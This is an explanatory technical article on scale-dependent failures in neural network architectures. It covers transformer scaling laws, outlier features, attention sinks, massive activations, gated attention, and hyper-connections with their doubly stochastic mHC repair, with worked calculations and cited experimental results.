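# Scale-dependent failure modes of new neural network architectures

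## What changes when a network is scaled up

A neural network's architecture specifies its operations, their order, and the connections between them. A scale-dependent failure is a fault in the architecture that is absent or invisible in small tests and appears when the network becomes larger, trains for longer or receives longer inputs. Most of the known cases come from large language models, nearly all of which use the transformer architecture. Developers who want to replace all or part of the transformer can rarely afford to try the replacement at full size first. They usually train small versions of the new design and of an established one, the baseline, and infer from the difference how the large versions would compare.

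That inference works often enough for developers to depend on it, but only under certain conditions. Beren, a researcher who writes about training large models, lists ten ways scaling can fail and describes scaling as "not an operation but a regime", which a developer stays in only while the training objective, data, architecture, optimiser and computing infrastructure all keep working. Beren admits that the list rests more on practical experience than on experiments.

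### The transformer block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer language model takes text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks with the same layout. Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

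Each block holds an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and both add their output to a running total that starts as the original token vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. The layers exchange information only through it. Because each layer adds to the stream, signals have a direct path from the first layer to the last, and whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it.

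Attention moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens, or attention logit, is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. For each query, the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights. If Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values, and d_k is the number of entries in a key, the operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. In the original model, it expanded 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative ones to zero, and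 reduced the result to 512 again.

The division by √d_k corrects a scale-dependent fault. Vaswani and colleagues noted that plain dot products did as well as an older form of attention when keys were short, but worse when keys were long. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance d_k, so the typical score grows with the square root of the key length. Large scores make the softmax put almost all its weight on one token, which nearly eliminates the gradient, the signal from which the network learns. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this explained the worse results but did not test it separately. The division has been standard since.

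Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. The original transformer applied it after each addition to the residual stream, while most current models apply it to the input of each layer. The optimiser is the rule that changes the parameters (the learned numbers) after each batch of training text, and the learning rate sets how large each change, or step, may be. Vaswani and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, raising the learning rate steadily over the first 4,000 steps and lowering it afterwards.

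### The measures of scale

Scaling up a network can increase its width (the length of the vectors in the residual stream), its depth (the number of blocks), or both. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) gives the parameter count of a standard transformer as about 12 × depth × width², excluding the tables that convert tokens to vectors. A model with 48 blocks of width 1,600 has about 1.5 billion parameters by this formula. Kaplan and colleagues found that the split between width and depth has little effect on the loss, with a model of 6 blocks of width 4,288 coming within 3% of the 48-block model's loss. The split matters a good deal when searching for failures, because an error that grows from block to block has eight times as many blocks to grow through in the 48-block model.

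The number of training tokens measures how long a run lasts, and the context length is how much text the model can take in at once. Mixture-of-experts models can also vary in their number of experts, which are parallel feed-forward networks. A small sub-network called a router sends each token to a few of them. MiniMax's M2 model has 256 experts, of which 8 process any given token, according to jianyuh (2026), in *Deep Dive into MiniMax-M2*. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which the gain from more experts shrank as the model grew, but they caution that this work held the number of training tokens fixed and may have underestimated the gain.

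Unlike the rest, numerical precision decreases. Developers of large runs save time and memory by storing numbers in fewer bits, so the full-size run may use coarser arithmetic than the small test did. Finally, reinforcement learning now usually follows pretraining, the training described so far. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores for the results. Beren notes that, unlike pretraining, this phase has no widely accepted public scaling law.

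A design can pass on one of these measures and fail on another. MiniMax compared full attention with a mixture that included sliding-window layers, where a token attends only to its recent neighbours. Raschka reports in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that both versions scored 99 on two long-input tasks at 32,000 tokens, but that on a word-extraction task at 128,000 tokens the mixture scored 72 and full attention scored 90. A claim that a design scales is therefore incomplete unless it specifies in which respect and how far.

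### Compute and the scaling law

Two formulas connect these measures to cost and to loss. The first is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derived the factor of six by counting. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, which gives 2N. Working out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, comes to roughly 5.9 × 10²³ operations by this rule. In a mixture of experts, N has to stand for the parameters that work on each token. M2 has about 230 billion in all and uses fewer than 10 billion at a time.

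The 6ND rule omits the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with context length. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, the ratio of this compute to the rest is the context length divided by twelve times the width. At a width of 5,120, it adds about 7% for a context of 4,096 tokens and equals the rest at about 61,000 tokens. Comparing architectures at equal 6ND therefore leaves out the compute saved by a design meant to process long inputs more efficiently.

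The second formula is the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never completely predictable. The term A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the formula to finished training runs.

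Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and found that the original constants fitted them badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens should reach a loss of about 2.53 (1.82 + 0.36 + 0.36). A model with Chinchilla's size and data should reach about 1.97 (1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08), using about 4,900 times the compute.

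In an earlier version of the law, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement to the earlier experiments, many of which used models below 100 million parameters, with one learning-rate schedule for every length of run. In the meantime, several laboratories had trained very large models on about 300 billion tokens each, far too few by the later estimate. The small runs had led to the wrong allocation of compute even though the architecture, the transformer, stayed the same. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the corrected law's predictions also worsen as the gap in compute grows between the runs used for fitting and the run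 to predict.

The constants are specific to one architecture, dataset and training recipe, so a new architecture needs its own. The formula also describes only runs that went well, and has no term for a run that breaks down partway through.

### How a small test misses a failure

Some effects compound with depth. If every block enlarges the signal in the residual stream by 2%, the signal grows 1.6-fold over 24 blocks and 12-fold over 126, the depth of the largest Llama 3 model. The same block therefore causes a harmless drift in the small model but a serious fault in the large one. Hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several that the network mixes at every layer, carry this risk. Effects also compound over training steps. An internal value may grow too slowly to notice over 10,000 steps, but the full run may last a million.

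Other quantities do no harm until they cross a threshold. A common 16-bit number format cannot represent anything above 65,504, so an internal value that peaks at 7,000 in the small test is safe but overflows if it grows tenfold in the full run. The threshold can also depend on what the model is able to learn. Beren gives the example of a causal leak, a programming error that lets a trace of the future text reach the model that is supposed to predict it. A small model lacks the capacity to find and exploit the leak, but a large one learns to rely on it and collapses.

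A design that is better at small scale may also become worse at large scale, and the scale at which the two designs perform equally is called the crossover. Suppose the baseline follows the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, and an invented rival differs only in having A = 271 and a = 0.32. At 100 million parameters the rival's loss is lower by 0.05, which most researchers would call a clear win. At 1 billion the two have equal loss. At 70 billion the rival is behind, and does no better than the baseline would with about 50 billion. Beren suggests that such cases can be expected because an assumption about language built in by hand saves a small model from having to learn it, but constrains a large model that could have learned something more accurate. Crossovers are hard to predict from small runs alone. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared two placements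 of normalisation. One fitting method predicted a crossover beyond the sizes they had tested, while another, which assumed the same E for both designs, predicted none.

Sometimes a test does not measure the ability that a design has lost. If one token in a thousand depends on recalling something far back in the text, and the loss on those tokens rises by 2, the average loss rises by only 0.002, which is easy to mistake for random variation between runs. Benchmarks can also miss such a weakness. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, MiniMax describes an earlier hybrid design whose small versions matched full attention on the leaderboards, but whose large version was weak at reasoning that combines several facts.

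A sound design may also lose a small-scale comparison because nobody tuned it properly. Lourie and colleagues found that small models depend far more than large ones on well-chosen settings such as the learning rate.

### Kinds of failure and the cost of finding them late

Different kinds of faults show different signs to developers. A training failure appears in the loss curve, either as a sudden rise (a loss spike) from which the run may recover, or as divergence, where the loss grows without recovery. Larger models do not always have these problems. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three mixture-of-experts models, the largest trained on 17 trillion tokens, that had no loss spikes, although the developers gave the largest a new method for distributing work among its experts.

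An arithmetic failure occurs when the number format cannot hold or distinguish the values the network computes. Overflow usually shows up as invalid numbers, but rounding error may degrade a run for weeks with no visible event. In a failure of ability, the training curve looks healthy but the finished model cannot do something the baseline can, such as find a detail in a long document. In a failure of behaviour, the model has the ability but acts differently from what its developers expected based on small versions. This kind is the hardest to catch early, as Elhage and colleagues imply when they note that users still discover unknown and sometimes problematic behaviours years after a model is trained. One kind of failure can also cause another. For example, growing attention logits can overflow and make the run diverge.

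Ordinary programming errors can look like any of these failures. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, restarted its 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 run from the beginning after 1 trillion tokens because the model was underperforming. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (jianyuh, 2025) traces the problem to code that gave the same random seed to every processor sharing a split weight matrix. A model small enough for one processor never runs that code. Hugging Face notes in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) that published reports show only what worked, so any count of failures taken from the literature will be too low.

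Discovering a failure late wastes a lot of compute because training compute rises steeply with scale. When parameters and tokens increase in proportion, training compute, approximated by 6ND, grows with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Hoffmann and colleagues observe that developers can typically train the largest models only once.

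Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen, had a training recipe that was stable at 8 billion parameters and in a trial at 70 billion. At 32 billion, loss spikes came more often than before, and by step 80,000 the team could no longer prevent them. The run had by then consumed 2.68 trillion tokens, or about 5 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND rule, nearly as much as Chinchilla's entire training run. The team tried limiting the size of each update, rebuilding the optimiser state and switching optimisers, but none of these solved the problem. They then changed the architecture by adding normalisation of the queries and keys, while keeping the existing weights, and the loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens. They had considered this change at the outset and left it out, which they put down to "some hubris from our 8B experience". They were fortunate that the fault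 appeared during the run and could be fixed in a half-trained model, since a missing ability may be discovered only after training is finished.

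## How the transformer's own scale-dependent properties were discovered

In 2024, seven years after the transformer was introduced, researchers were still discovering basic properties of its larger versions. This suggests that a scale-dependent property can go unnoticed for years, even in an architecture that thousands of people use and study.

Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI made the first discovery by deliberately testing the effect of size. They wanted a language model that could take on a new task without further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes the result, GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters that could often perform a new task when its input included a few worked examples. Smaller versions were much worse at this. Given examples of two-digit addition, a version with 13 billion parameters answered correctly about half the time, and the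 largest nearly always. While studying how trained transformers compute their answers, Olsson and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that a particular kind of attention head is responsible for much of this ability.

Three later discoveries began with a failure. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (*LLM.int8()*, 2022) wanted to halve the memory needed to run large models, and found that the usual compression methods failed on the largest ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023) wanted chatbots to run indefinitely, and found that models broke down once the first few tokens had dropped out of memory. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023) investigated why the image model DINOv2 did poorly with an object-finding method that had worked well on its predecessor. A fourth paper,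 *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), studied the largest values inside language models directly.

The table lists the six discoveries. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Property | Found by | Years after 2017 | Where it showed | Key number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples in the prompt | Brown and colleagues | 3 | Most clearly at 175 billion parameters | Two-digit addition: about half right at 13 billion, nearly all at 175 billion |
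| Induction heads | Elhage and colleagues (role in learning from the prompt: Olsson and colleagues) | 4 (role: 5) | Small models as well as large | At least 2 layers needed |
| Outlier features | Dettmers and colleagues | 5 | Every layer from 6.7 billion parameters | 65% of layers affected at 6 billion, 100% at 6.7 billion |
| Attention sinks | Xiao and colleagues | 6 | From 160 million parameters | Perplexity 5.40 with the first four tokens, 5,158 without |
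| High-norm tokens in image models | Darcet and colleagues | 6 | The three largest of six DINOv2 sizes | About 2% of tokens, with 10 times the usual norm |
| Massive activations | Sun, Chen and colleagues | 7 | Many models, among them LLaMA2-7B | Up to 100,000 times other values |

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2024) calls this operation match-and-copy. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again. A head in an earlier layer has already recorded in the vector for "Lovelace" that "Ada" came before it. A head in a later layer attends to "Lovelace" because "Ada" preceded it, and makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next token. The mechanism needs at least two layers because the second head depends on what the first has written to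 the residual stream.

These heads form abruptly, in a short window of training in which the model also becomes much better at using its context. Olsson and colleagues found that the window did not coincide with a scheduled change in the learning rate or another training setting. Some small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change. Singh and colleagues intervened on the network's internal values during training and identified three subcircuits that must work together before an induction head forms, which helps explain why the change is abrupt.

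Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. If this carries over to real language models, doubling the context length quadruples that time, and a short test run on long inputs could end before the heads have formed.

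Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads in 2021 in small models with only two attention layers. Researchers could have trained such models in 2017, but the discovery came late because hardly anyone was examining the internals of trained transformers.

### Outlier features

Language models normally store and multiply numbers in 16 or 32 bits. Dettmers and colleagues converted these numbers to 8-bit integers, which is called quantisation. The simplest method divides every number in a matrix by the largest magnitude in it, multiplies by 127 and rounds. If the largest magnitude is 3, the values that can be represented are 0.024 apart. A single value of 60 widens the gap to 0.47, and every number with a magnitude below 0.24 rounds to zero.

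This method raised the perplexity of a series of language models from Meta, from 14.43 to 15.11 at 2.7 billion parameters and from 12.45 to 19.08 at 13 billion, so the larger model was worse than the smaller one after compression. The cause was a few dimensions in the network's internal vectors whose values were up to 20 times larger than the rest. Dettmers and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, an input of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six dimensions.

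The network depended on these outlier dimensions. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while removing the same number of random dimensions raised it by 0.1%. Dettmers and colleagues therefore kept the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and the remaining 99.9% of values in 8 bits, which brought the 13-billion-parameter model back to a perplexity of 12.45.

Studies before 2022 had found outlier dimensions in BERT, a family of much smaller transformers, and linked them to normalisation and to how often words occur in the training text. These dimensions became a serious obstacle only when people tried to compress models with billions of parameters.

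### Attention sinks

While a language model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Xiao and colleagues tested capping this memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. With only the last 1,024 tokens in memory, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a perplexity of 5,158, far too high for the model to be useful. Keeping the first four tokens and the last 1,020 lowered the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the benefit of keeping them came almost entirely from their position rather than their content.

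This happens because the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one. If a head compares its query with 1,000 earlier tokens and none are relevant, it still cannot give every token a weight of zero. If all the scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 0.001 and the head adds the average of 1,000 irrelevant values to the residual stream.

Training can avoid this by giving one token a high score for almost any query. If that token scores 10 and the other 999 score 0, its weight is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 999), or about 96%. If its value vector is also small, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Xiao and colleagues named such a token an attention sink. The first token works well as a sink because every later token can attend to it. When it drops out of memory, the denominator loses its e¹⁰ term, so every remaining token's weight rises 23-fold. The head then outputs the irrelevant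 average that the sink had suppressed.

A test on a small model would have revealed the attention sink, but not how much damage removing it could do. Xiao and colleagues trained a standard model with 160 million parameters, and its perplexity rose only from 18.05 to 27.87 without the first four tokens. Among larger models, the damage varied by family. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B and from 12.09 to 21.62 in Pythia-12B. A developer who had tested only Falcon might have concluded that dropping the first tokens was acceptable.

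### High-norm tokens and massive activations

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Darcet and colleagues found that about 2% of the patches in DINOv2 had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others, mostly in uniform background areas. These vectors held little information about their own patch but a lot about the whole image. A simple classifier given one of them recognised types of aircraft with 79% accuracy, compared with 17% when given an ordinary patch's vector. The researchers concluded that the network was reusing dispensable patches as working memory.

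They fixed this by adding a few blank, trainable tokens, called registers, to the input and discarding them at the end. With registers, the high-norm patches disappeared, and DINOv2's score on one object-finding test rose from 35.3 to 55.4. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to correct trained models without retraining them, by editing the activity of the neurons that create the high-norm tokens.

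In language models, the equivalent tokens carry massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual criterion, a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Massive activations occur at very few tokens, unlike outlier features, which appear at most of them. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly change with the input, so the network can use them as constants. Attention also concentrates on the tokens that carry them, which links massive activations to attention sinks.

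*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced, step by step, how very large activations lead to attention sinks in the Llama and Qwen model families. One or two early feed-forward layers multiply two projections of their input together, so their output grows with the square of the input. If a token's vector points in a particular direction, the result can reach the thousands. The residual stream carries these values forward until a late layer cancels them by adding their negatives. In the layers between, normalisation divides the vector by its own size, which shrinks every ordinary entry to nearly zero. All the affected tokens then have nearly the same key, and the attention heads can learn to give that key a high score.

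This account is recent, and researchers still disagree about parts of it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also places the origin in one early stage of the network and reports no gradual build-up. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes massive activations to a single entry in the input of one feed-forward layer that triggers them once it passes a threshold. It also reports that an explanation published earlier in 2026 holds for only a few models.

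### Whether size causes the outliers

Outlier features affected 65% of the layers and 35% of the token positions in a model with 6 billion parameters, and all of the layers and 75% of the positions in one with 6.7 billion. This jump is not clear evidence of a sharp threshold, because the models differed in more than size. The smaller was GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, and the larger came from Meta.

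Dettmers and colleagues also plotted the same models against their perplexity on a common set of texts, and the jump became a smooth curve. The number of outlier features rose steadily as perplexity fell, but did not rise steadily as parameters increased. They therefore regarded size as only one of several causes, along with the amount and quality of training data, and suggested that trends in small models might give early warning of the jump.

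Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues noticed that Meta's OPT-175B degraded badly under 8-bit quantisation, while BLOOM-176B, a model of almost the same size, did not. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), they tested how training choices affected this degradation. They trained one architecture repeatedly from scratch and varied four settings, including the 16-bit number format and weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero at every step.

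At 6 billion parameters, quantisation reduced accuracy by 0.09% when the model was trained with a weight decay of 0.1, and by 1.36% with 0.001. Training in fp16, which overflows above 65,504, made the model more sensitive to quantisation than training in bf16, which covers a much wider range with the same number of bits. With the best settings, a 52-billion-parameter model lost less than 0.3%. Meta's OPT-66B, the nearest in size, had lost about 42% on a smaller set of tasks. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) later confirmed that higher weight decay helps with 3-bit and 4-bit quantisation, but found that the learning rate matters more.

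Ahmadian and colleagues measured the damage from quantisation, which is only an indirect sign of outliers. They found no clear relation between that damage and the number of outlier features as Dettmers and colleagues had defined them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues provided more direct evidence by recording the largest activation in models that all had about 7 billion parameters.

| Change to the 7-billion-parameter model | Largest activation | Perplexity |
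|---|---|---|
| None (standard recipe) | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Extra normalisation of each layer's output | 520 | 9.8 |
| First 1,024 positions left out of the training loss | 38,470 | 10.1 |

The largest activation thus varied by a factor of more than 70 with no change in size and little change in perplexity.

The evidence suggests that larger models are more prone to outliers, but that the training recipe largely determines how severe they become. Ahmadian and colleagues saw almost no damage from quantisation in models of 410 million parameters, and had to use models of 6 billion to tell good training recipes from bad ones. *S2D* (2026) reports that outliers in vision models get worse as the scale and duration of pretraining increase. Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens only in the larger versions of DINOv2, but two image models trained with other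 methods had them at a size where DINOv2 did not.

### Gated attention

If attention sinks form because an attention head cannot output zero, a head that can should not need a sink. Xiao and colleagues tried adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which lets the attention weights sum to less than 1. A 160-million-parameter model trained this way still relied on its first tokens. Putting a trainable placeholder token at the start of every training text worked better. The placeholder serves as the sink, so a chatbot only has to keep that one token in memory as a sink.

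Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output of an attention head by a gate, σ(XW). Here X is the vector of the current token, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gate value near 0 almost entirely removes the head's output for that token.

In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activation, averaged over the layers, from 1,053 to 94. It also improved perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. The first token still received 36.4% of the attention when the gate had the same learned values for every token, and 45.1% when the gate could not go below 0.5. To remove the attention sink, the gate therefore has to depend on the current token and be able to close almost completely.

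Sun, Canziani and colleagues obtained a similar result at 7 billion parameters, where their measure of how common sinks are fell from 46.0% to 4.5%. They regard sinks as a learned substitute for a gate. In their other experiments, sinks and massive activations did not change together. Extra normalisation removed most of the massive activations but left the sink measure at 44.7%. Leaving early positions out of the training loss reduced the sink measure to 13.0% and made the massive activations ten times larger.

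The harm a sink does can depend on scale, in this case context length. Qiu and colleagues trained models with and without the gate to handle 32,000 tokens, and the two scored almost the same on a long-input benchmark at that length, 79.8 with the gate and 79.5 without. They then extended both models to 128,000 tokens by rescaling their position encodings, and the gated model scored 58.8 while the ordinary one scored 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the sinks cannot adapt to the altered positions, but they offer no theory of why. The gate also makes each attention layer more expressive, so part of its benefit may be unrelated to sinks.

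### Implications for a new design

Part of the delay in discovering the transformer's scale-dependent properties was unavoidable. The largest model in the 2017 paper had 213 million parameters, so nobody could then have observed a problem that becomes severe at billions of parameters. But induction heads need only two layers, and attention sinks were present at 160 million parameters. Models suitable for finding both had been available for years before anyone ran the right tests.

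Researchers testing a new architecture can now check it for properties already found in transformers. Once they have trained a small model, they can quickly measure how much attention goes to the first token, how the largest activation compares with the median, and how much 8-bit quantisation reduces accuracy. These checks are most useful where the new design keeps parts of the transformer. For example, *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) finds attention sinks in hybrid models, which keep some full-attention layers. The sinks fall on the first token, on punctuation and on words such as "the" and "of", much as in ordinary transformers. A new component may have side effects that nobody has described, and checks designed for the transformer could miss them.

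Researchers noticed outlier features, attention sinks and high-norm tokens when they compressed a model, removed part of its memory or passed its internal vectors to another program. The training loss had not revealed them. Developers of a new design can try all three deliberately, at several model sizes and several points in training. The high-norm tokens in DINOv2, for instance, appeared only after a third of the training run.

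The test models also need to resemble the full-size model in details such as key length. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues reduced the length of the keys in each head from 128 to 16, their measure of sinks fell from 46.0% to 9.8%. A small model with short keys could therefore lack sinks that the large one will have.

If a design has been studied for only a few months, the lack of reported oddities is weak evidence that it has none. The transformer's outlier features took five years to attract wide notice, and a gate that removes its attention sinks at scale took eight. Even thorough tests apply only to the recipe the developers used. If they later change the weight decay, number format or mix of context lengths, they need to repeat the tests, because each of these choices altered the transformer's outliers or its sensitivity to quantisation.

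## Working out on paper which parts will break

A developer can often find a fault that compounds from layer to layer from the design's equations, before training anything. The developer writes the signal at a late layer in terms of the signal at an early one, finds the largest factor by which the layers in between could multiply it, and checks how this factor changes as the network grows. The developer then repeats the calculation for the gradient, which travels from the last layer back to the first.

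For the standard residual stream the calculation is short. Let x₁ be the vector that enters the first layer, counting the attention and feed-forward parts of a block as separate layers, and let F_k be the output of layer k. After K layers the stream holds

x₁ + F₁ + F₂ + … + F_K.

The original vector reaches the end of the residual stream multiplied by exactly 1, whether the depth K is 24 or 240, and the gradient has a direct path back with the same factor. If a component multiplies the stream at every layer, that 1 becomes a product of K factors, which grows or shrinks exponentially with depth unless the factors stay very close to 1.

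Each output of a matrix multiplication inside a layer is a sum over the width, so it can grow as the network gets wider. The typical sum grows with the square root of the width if the weights are unrelated to the inputs, as attention scores do with key dimension, but in proportion to the width if training has aligned the weights with the inputs. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the output by about 1.4 in the first case and 2 in the second, unless smaller initial weights and learning rates compensate. Maximal update parametrisation, covered in the next section, is designed to make these adjustments.

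### Hyper-connections

*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2024) replaces the single residual stream with n parallel streams, usually four, that all start as copies of the token vector. For each layer, the network learns n read weights, which combine the streams into the layer's input, and n write weights, which set how much of the output goes to each stream. For each layer it also learns an n × n matrix that mixes the streams. Part of each weight is the same for all tokens, and part depends on the current token. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, four streams add only 394,048.

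Let x_k now have one row per stream, and let r_k be the read weights, w_k the write weights and M_k the mixing matrix of layer k. Then

x_{k+1} = M_k x_k + w_k F_k(r_k x_k).

Applying this twice gives

x₃ = M₂M₁x₁ + M₂w₁F₁ + w₂F₂.

After K layers, the network has multiplied the original signal by M_K…M₂M₁, and each layer's output by all the later mixing matrices. A mixing matrix treats every position in the vectors alike, so the width of the streams does not appear in the product, and depth is the measure of scale to worry about.

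Inspecting the untrained network would not reveal the problem, because Zhu and colleagues start with every mixing matrix equal to the identity, which leaves the streams unmixed and makes the product the identity too. Nothing keeps the product at the identity during training. The part of each weight that depends on the token passes through a function that cannot exceed 1, but that part is also scaled by a learned factor, and the part that does not depend on the token has no limit.

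In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in models trained at DeepSeek. They define the forward gain of a matrix P as its largest row sum of absolute values, max_i Σ_j |P_ij|. If every number in the streams has magnitude at most 1, then after multiplication by P every number has magnitude at most this gain. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the transpose of P, so the backward gain is the largest column sum of absolute values. Because the matrices differ from token to token, they averaged the gains over a sequence of text.

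Their main test used a mixture-of-experts model with 27 billion parameters. With hyper-connections, its loss surged unexpectedly near step 12,000 of 50,000, and the size of the gradient became unstable at the same time. The gain of the product of the mixing matrices peaked at about 3,000, compared with 1 for a plain residual stream.

The model has 30 blocks and therefore 60 mixing matrices. A gain of only about 1.143 per matrix, the sixtieth root of 3,000, could account for the peak. A 4 × 4 matrix with ones on the diagonal has this gain if the other three entries in one row are each about 0.048. The table shows the effect of this gain, and of a smaller one for comparison, at the three depths that DeepSeek trained.

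| Model | Blocks | Mixing matrices | Product if the mean gain is 1.05 | Product if the mean gain is 1.143 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 12 | 24 | 3.2 | 25 |
| 9 billion | 18 | 36 | 5.8 | 123 |
| 27 billion | 30 | 60 | 19 | about 3,000 |

These products are illustrative. They assume the same mean gain at every size, and the product of the separate gains is only an upper bound on the gain of the combined matrix, which can be much lower. For example, a matrix that mixes two streams and has rows (1, 0.143) and (0.143, 1) has a gain of 1.143. Because all its entries are positive, the product of 60 copies has the full gain of 3,000. Changing one sign, so that the rows are (1, −0.143) and (0.143, 1), leaves the gain of each copy at 1.143. But this matrix mostly rotates the streams into one another, so the product of 60 copies has a gain of only about 2.6.

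A developer should therefore multiply the matrices that a small model has learned, work out the effective gain per layer by taking the root, and raise that to the power of the full-size model's depth. A small model with a gain of 25 across 24 matrices might train well, but the same gain per layer gives about 3,100 across 60 matrices, which is a clear warning. Another option is to test a narrow model with the full number of blocks, since width does not enter the product. At one eighth of the width, it has about one sixty-fourth of the parameters, though its matrices may not settle at the same values as the wide model's.

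### Constraining the mixing matrices

The simplest repair would be to fix every mixing matrix at the identity, but Xie and colleagues wanted to keep the mixing because it accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss from hyper-connections in their preliminary experiments. Their design, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are nonnegative and each row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the mean over the streams stays the same.

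A product of such matrices is also doubly stochastic. Let A and B be two of them and let **1** be a column of ones. The rows of B sum to 1, so B**1** = **1**, and therefore AB**1** = A**1** = **1**. The same argument from the left shows that the columns of AB sum to 1. The entries of AB are sums of products of non-negative numbers, so none is negative. The gain of the product is therefore exactly 1 in both directions, for any number of layers.

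mHC makes the network's matrix doubly stochastic by exponentiating each entry, so that all are positive, and then applying the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm. The algorithm divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeats. If the exponentiated matrix has rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), one round gives (0.615, 0.385) and (0.286, 0.714). The rows now sum to 1, but the columns sum to 0.90 and 1.10. Further rounds approach (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), where the rows and columns all sum to 1.

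Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds. The gain of the combined matrix in the 27-billion-parameter model then peaked at about 1.6. The loss surge disappeared, and the final loss was 0.021 lower than with an ordinary residual stream. With four streams, mHC increased training time by 6.7%, after DeepSeek had rewritten much of the low-level code. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured increases of 7% to 27% with their own efficient version, and the increase was largest in the narrowest models. mHC adds less than 1% to the arithmetic. Most of the extra time goes into moving the wider stream in and out of memory, which a comparison at equal 6ND would miss.

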